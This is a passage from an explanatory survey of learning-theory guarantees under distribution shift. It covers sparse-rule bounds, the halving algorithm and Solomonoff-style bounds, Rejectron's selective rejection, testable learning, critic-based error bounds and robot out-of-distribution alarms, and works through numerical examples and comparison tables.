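The theorem also takes the features as given. Sparsity favours "green" over "grue", but it would favour "grue" if the inputs were described with a grue-like feature. Aaronson and colleagues answer that experience already comes divided into distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. That is plausible for some tasks, but in image recognition the features are pixels, and no small set of pixels shows whether a photograph contains a cat.

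They therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on k weighted sums of the features. The choice of coordinates then matters less, because the same sums can be computed after rotating the data. But their bound on the VC dimension grows in proportion to n instead of log n, and they have to restrict how the rule uses the sums, because otherwise the VC dimension can be infinite. If recognising a cat takes a great many such sums, the two sources must still agree on nearly everything in the picture.

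In a small experiment, Aaronson and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, a simple linear model, on census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then tested it on census data from Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 input columns the model used.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy, held-out Californians | Accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
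| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last three models scored almost the same in California, but the densest one did much worse in Texas. Some of its extra columns had distributions that differed more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues treat this only as an association, because they compared the columns one at a time and do not know which ones the true rule uses.

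A team that cannot name the relevant features might collect data from many sources instead. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that the past sources and the new one are independent draws from a single "meta-distribution". For example, a coffee retailer has to stock a new product before selling any of it, but has sales records for related products. The method uses these records to build a set of plausible demand distributions, then picks the stock level with the best worst-case result across the set. Li and colleagues prove that the set will probably include the new source's distribution. The method still relies on a same-distribution assumption, but applies it to whole sources, as in the earlier case where a team held out whole websites. They tested the method on inventory and investment portfolio problems, not on neural networks.

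### Correction after every prediction

Another branch of theory makes no assumption about where the cases come from. It assumes instead that the learner finds out the right answer after each prediction. The simplest method of this kind is the halving algorithm:

1. Begin with every rule in a finite class, one of which is always right.
2. For each new case, give the answer that most of the remaining rules give.
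3. When the right answer arrives, discard every rule that got the case wrong.

Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and it discards them. After M mistakes, at most |H|/2^M rules remain. The perfect rule is never discarded, so at least one rule always remains, and M is at most log₂|H|. A class of 2^20 rules therefore allows at most 20 mistakes, however many cases there are, even if an adversary who knows the algorithm chooses each case.

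This bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen. The algorithm could answer a million cases correctly and then get the first 20 from a new source wrong. As with retraining in Christiano's low-stakes setting, that is acceptable only if those errors do no irreversible harm. The bound also depends on continued feedback. If a hospital freezes a classifier and stops supplying the correct answers, the classifier can repeat the same mistake on every similar patient.

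When no rule is perfect, the learner can weigh the rules instead of discarding them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes a pool of predictors, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The learner gives predictor i a starting weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to no more than 1, and predicts with the weighted average. After each answer, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the predictor had given to that answer, then rescales the weights. The loss on a case is −log₂ of the probability given to the right answer, so a probability of 100% costs nothing, 50% costs one bit and 25% costs two. On every possible sequence,

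total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of predictor i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The bound holds because the learner's probability for the whole sequence is a weighted sum of the predictors' probabilities, so it is at least wᵢ times the probability that predictor i gives the sequence. Taking logarithms gives the bound. With 2^20 equally weighted predictors, the last term is 20 bits, so if one predictor is perfect, the learner's total loss is at most 20 bits. The learner loses more than one bit each time it gives the right answer a probability below 1/2, so the earlier limit of 20 mistakes still holds.

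In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed putting every computer program into the pool, with a weight that roughly halves for each extra bit of length. The learner's extra loss is then at most about the length in bits of the shortest program that describes how the labels arise. This limit stays the same however the inputs shift. If the labels change meaning, the program must also describe that change, which makes it longer and raises the limit.

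No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg gives an argument for this that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable method eventually predicted every computable sequence of zeros and ones. Someone could build a sequence by running the method and always choosing a next digit to which it gives a probability of at most 50%. This sequence is computable, but the method loses at least one bit at every step, so it never learns to predict the sequence.

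The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a constant to every length, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so for a particular set of data the limit could be useful in one language and meaningless in another.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a similar bound for neural networks. The learner is Bayesian, which here means that it averages the predictions of all possible settings of the weights within some range and updates the average after every label. For any single setting w*, and any tolerance t, the total loss over N cases satisfies

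total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w* + C + Nt.

If a fraction F of all weight settings give log-probabilities within t bits of those of w* on every possible input, C is log₂(1/F). C is therefore small when many settings behave like w*, much as a short program has a large weight.

Suppose that F is 2^−10,000 for a tolerance of 0.001 bits. Over a million cases, the learner loses at most 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 bits more than w*, or about 0.011 bits per case. Over the first 1,000 cases, the limit is about 10 bits per case, whereas guessing evenly between two answers would lose only one bit per case, so the bound becomes informative only after many corrections. The bound also allows all 11,000 bits to be lost immediately after a change of source.

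Bushnaq's C counts only settings that match w* on every input, because the guarantee assumes nothing about the source of the inputs. The corresponding theory for a fixed distribution counts settings that do well on average, which is an easier condition to meet. If some inputs can be ruled out, such as images above a certain brightness, C may be smaller.

This result is hard to apply to the networks people use, because ordinary training settles on one set of weights instead of averaging over all of them, and Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C for a real network. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction can explain why networks generalise. With a suitable choice of programming language, any computable method counts as an approximation to it, so we learn little about a particular network by calling it one. This objection applies less to Bushnaq's bound, because the bound uses the network's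 own space of weights. But the bound still requires a setting w* that predicts well and has a small enough C, and only evidence about the network and the task can establish that one exists.

### Permission not to answer

If one of the rules is perfect, a learner can avoid all mistakes by answering only when all the remaining rules agree and asking for the answer otherwise. But each question might eliminate only one rule, so with 2^20 rules the learner could ask over a million questions, whereas the halving algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes.

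Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a way to need far fewer refusals by letting the learner see a batch of unlabelled cases from the new source. It receives n labelled examples from D and n unlabelled ones from D′, and chooses both a rule h and a set of cases that it is willing to answer. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of D that it rejects + share of D′ that it answers wrongly ≤ ε.

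The guarantee limits rejections on the old source, D, but no fixed limit is possible on the new source, D′, because the learner ought to reject every new case if the new cases have nothing in common with the old ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the learner's rejection rate on D′ exceeds its rate on D by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event.

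The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then searches the same class for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It rejects the new examples on which the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining examples until it finds no such classifier. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were still wrong on many of the accepted examples, the search would have found the true rule and continued.

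For a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner wrongly answers at most 2e of the new cases and rejects at most e of the old ones, where

e = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For straight lines in the plane, d is 3. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples from each source, e is about 16%, which permits wrong answers on up to 32% of the new cases. With a million from each, the limits fall to about 3.7% for wrong answers and 1.9% for rejections. Ordinary PAC learning with a perfect rule needs roughly ten times as much data for a tenfold improvement, but here it takes about 100 times as much. They also prove that for some classes no method can avoid this slower rate.

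These guarantees hold even if an adversary sees h before choosing the new cases. An adversary who finds one picture that h gets wrong can submit it 1,000 times. Each copy may look normal, and a system that judges each case separately cannot detect the repetition. Rejectron can detect it because it examines the whole batch.

Rejectron can reject inputs that an ordinary classifier would label correctly. If the class includes the rule that flips when the corner pixel turns yellow, Rejectron will reject every yellow-cornered photograph, although an ordinary classifier would probably get them right. The labels also have to keep their meaning. If the best rule in the class has an error of up to η on both sources, the best possible bound on errors and rejections together is on the order of √η, so an unavoidable error of 1% can lead to a combined rate of around 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues warn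 against using the method where it would reject some groups of people more often than others. For example, a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might reject photographs of dark-skinned people. They recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

They trained a simplified version on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It rejected mostly capitals and classified the letters it accepted with high accuracy.

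### Rejecting the whole batch

Klivans and colleagues let the learner make a single decision about the new source. It examines the unlabelled batch and either rejects it or accepts it and supplies a rule. Their definition has two requirements, each of which must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the rule's error on D′ is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

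For linear rules, a test can be both quick and safe. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, the true boundary is a line through the origin, and the training data fix the line's angle to within one degree. Only the labels of points in the narrow wedges between the possible lines are then uncertain. The learner counts the new points that fall in the wedges and can accept if there are few, however much the new points differ from the training points elsewhere.

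Another of their methods compares averages, correlations and more complicated products of the inputs in the two sources. If these match closely enough, the method fits a polynomial to the training data and predicts with its sign. It works for decision trees and several other classes, and for each it is much faster than calculating the domain adaptation distance.

The algorithms assume a particular kind of training distribution, such as a bell curve or independent coin tosses, so they are not distribution-free in Valiant's sense. When no rule fits both sources perfectly, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can avoid that. Some classes also take much longer to learn this way. For rules in which switching a feature on can never change the answer from "yes" to "no", ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly the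 square root of the number of features, while learning with a sound and complete test takes time exponential in the number of features. For 100 features, ignoring constants, that is about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10.

Completeness is a weak guarantee for someone who expects the data source to change. It ensures acceptance only when the input distribution has not shifted at all, so a learner may reject a batch that its rule would have predicted accurately.

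### Looking for the worst plausible rival

Rosenfeld and Garg aim for an error estimate that a team can calculate for a large network it has already trained. Like Rejectron, their method searches for a second model that agrees with the network on the old source and disagrees with it on the new one. It uses the size of the disagreement to estimate how high the network's error could be, rather than rejecting cases as Rejectron does.

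The network's error on D′ equals its error on D plus the increase between the two. The increase is also the rate at which the network disagrees with the true labels on D′ minus the rate at which it disagrees with them on D. The team does not know the true labels on D′, but it can train a second classifier, the critic, to make the same difference as large as possible. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the truth is no worse for the network than the critic is. With probability at least 1 − δ,

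error on D′ ≤ measured error on D + measured difference for the critic + √((n + 4n′) ln(1/δ) / (2nn′)),

where n and n′ are the numbers of test cases from the old and new sources.

Suppose a network gets 5% of the old cases wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old cases and 25% of the new ones. With 10,000 cases from each source and δ = 0.01, the bound on the network's error on the new cases is 5 + (25 − 2) + 3.4 = 31.4%, where the 3.4 allows for sampling error. This calculation compares other rules only with this network, whereas the domain adaptation distance compares every pair of rules in the class.

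The critic is also a linear classifier that works with the network's own features or output scores. A more flexible critic could almost always disagree with the network on all the new data, which would make the bound vacuous. The restriction prevents this, but it is also why the guarantee is only "almost" provable. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that real-world labels are not chosen to make a particular network fail.

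They tested the bound on 11 collections of images, including satellite pictures and medical slides, with standard networks of the ResNet and DenseNet families. These are the results for networks trained in ways that do not deliberately hide the difference between sources:

| Method | Bound or estimate at least as high as the true error | Average distance from the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Critic using all the network's features | 100% | 28 points |
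| Critic using output scores only | 98.9% | 15 points |
| Four earlier estimates | 10% to 29% | 7 to 11 points |

The earlier methods' estimates were closer to the true error on average, but they usually understated it. A hospital deciding whether to use a network might prefer a pessimistic figure that is nearly always valid.

The assumption is more likely to fail after domain-adversarial training, which makes a network's features look alike for both sources. This leaves few differences for the critic to use, whether or not the network's predictions are right. For such networks, the version with output scores gave a valid bound only 75% of the time. Confirming the assumption for a particular shift requires labels from the new source. Using such labels, Rosenfeld and Garg could prove with high confidence that the assumption had held on more than half of the datasets.

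### A broken guarantee as an alarm

A guarantee that assumes the same distribution can also help detect a change in distribution that worsens performance. Farid, Veer and Majumdar trained robot policies with PAC-Bayes bounds on their average cost in the training distribution (*Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*). If a robot's average cost in use is well above the bound, the robot has probably left that distribution.

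Suppose a robot arm's failure rate is bounded at 20%, but the arm drops seven of the first ten objects in a new workplace, which is 50 percentage points above the bound. If the move had not raised the failure rate, the probability of a result at least this bad would be at most e^(−2 × 10 × 0.5²), or about 0.7%. This calculation assumes that the bound is valid, which the training guarantee ensures only with high probability.

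The alarm ignores changes that do not affect the task, so a new wall colour will not trigger it if the robot works as well as before. Farid and colleagues tested the method on neural-network policies for grasping objects in simulation and for flying a real drone among obstacles and in wind, and it detected harmful changes within a handful of trials. But the robot has to fail several times first, so the method is better suited to tasks where failure does little harm, such as picking up mugs, than to those where a crash could injure people. It also does not bound the robot's error in the new environment.

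### What each guarantee costs

| Result | Main assumption | Promise | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation bound | The sources look alike to every pair of rules, and one rule does well on both | A limit on the new error | Hard to compute and usually vacuous |
| Overlap | No sizeable group of new cases was too rare in training | Error of at most ε | 1/ρ times as much data, or 1/ρ² without a perfect rule |
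| Sparse rules | The features that either rule uses keep their joint distribution | Error of at most ε, whatever the other features do | Someone must choose suitable features |
| Many sources (Li and colleagues) | Old and new sources come from one meta-distribution | A decision that probably holds up on the new source | Data from several related sources |
| Halving, Solomonoff and Bushnaq | The pool contains a good predictor | A limit on total loss, in any order | The right answer after every prediction, and no control over when errors fall |
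| Rejectron | Labels keep their meaning | Few wrong answers on the new source | An unlabelled batch, and possibly many rejections |
| Testable learning | The training inputs have a known form | Low error whenever the test accepts | The test may reject harmless changes |
| Critic (Rosenfeld and Garg) | The truth is no worse than the critic | A limit on the new error | An unlabelled sample and a loose bound |
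| Alarm (Farid and colleagues) | The robot can measure its own costs | Few false alarms | Failures before the warning |

Only the last two guarantees have been tested on neural networks of the kind people use in practice. Rosenfeld and Garg tested image networks with millions of weights, and Farid and colleagues tested policies that controlled a drone. Goldwasser and colleagues' experiment used small pictures of letters, and Aaronson and colleagues' used logistic regression. Klivans and colleagues' algorithms are for linear rules, decision trees and similar classes. Bushnaq's bound covers neural networks in principle, but no one has measured its value for any of them.
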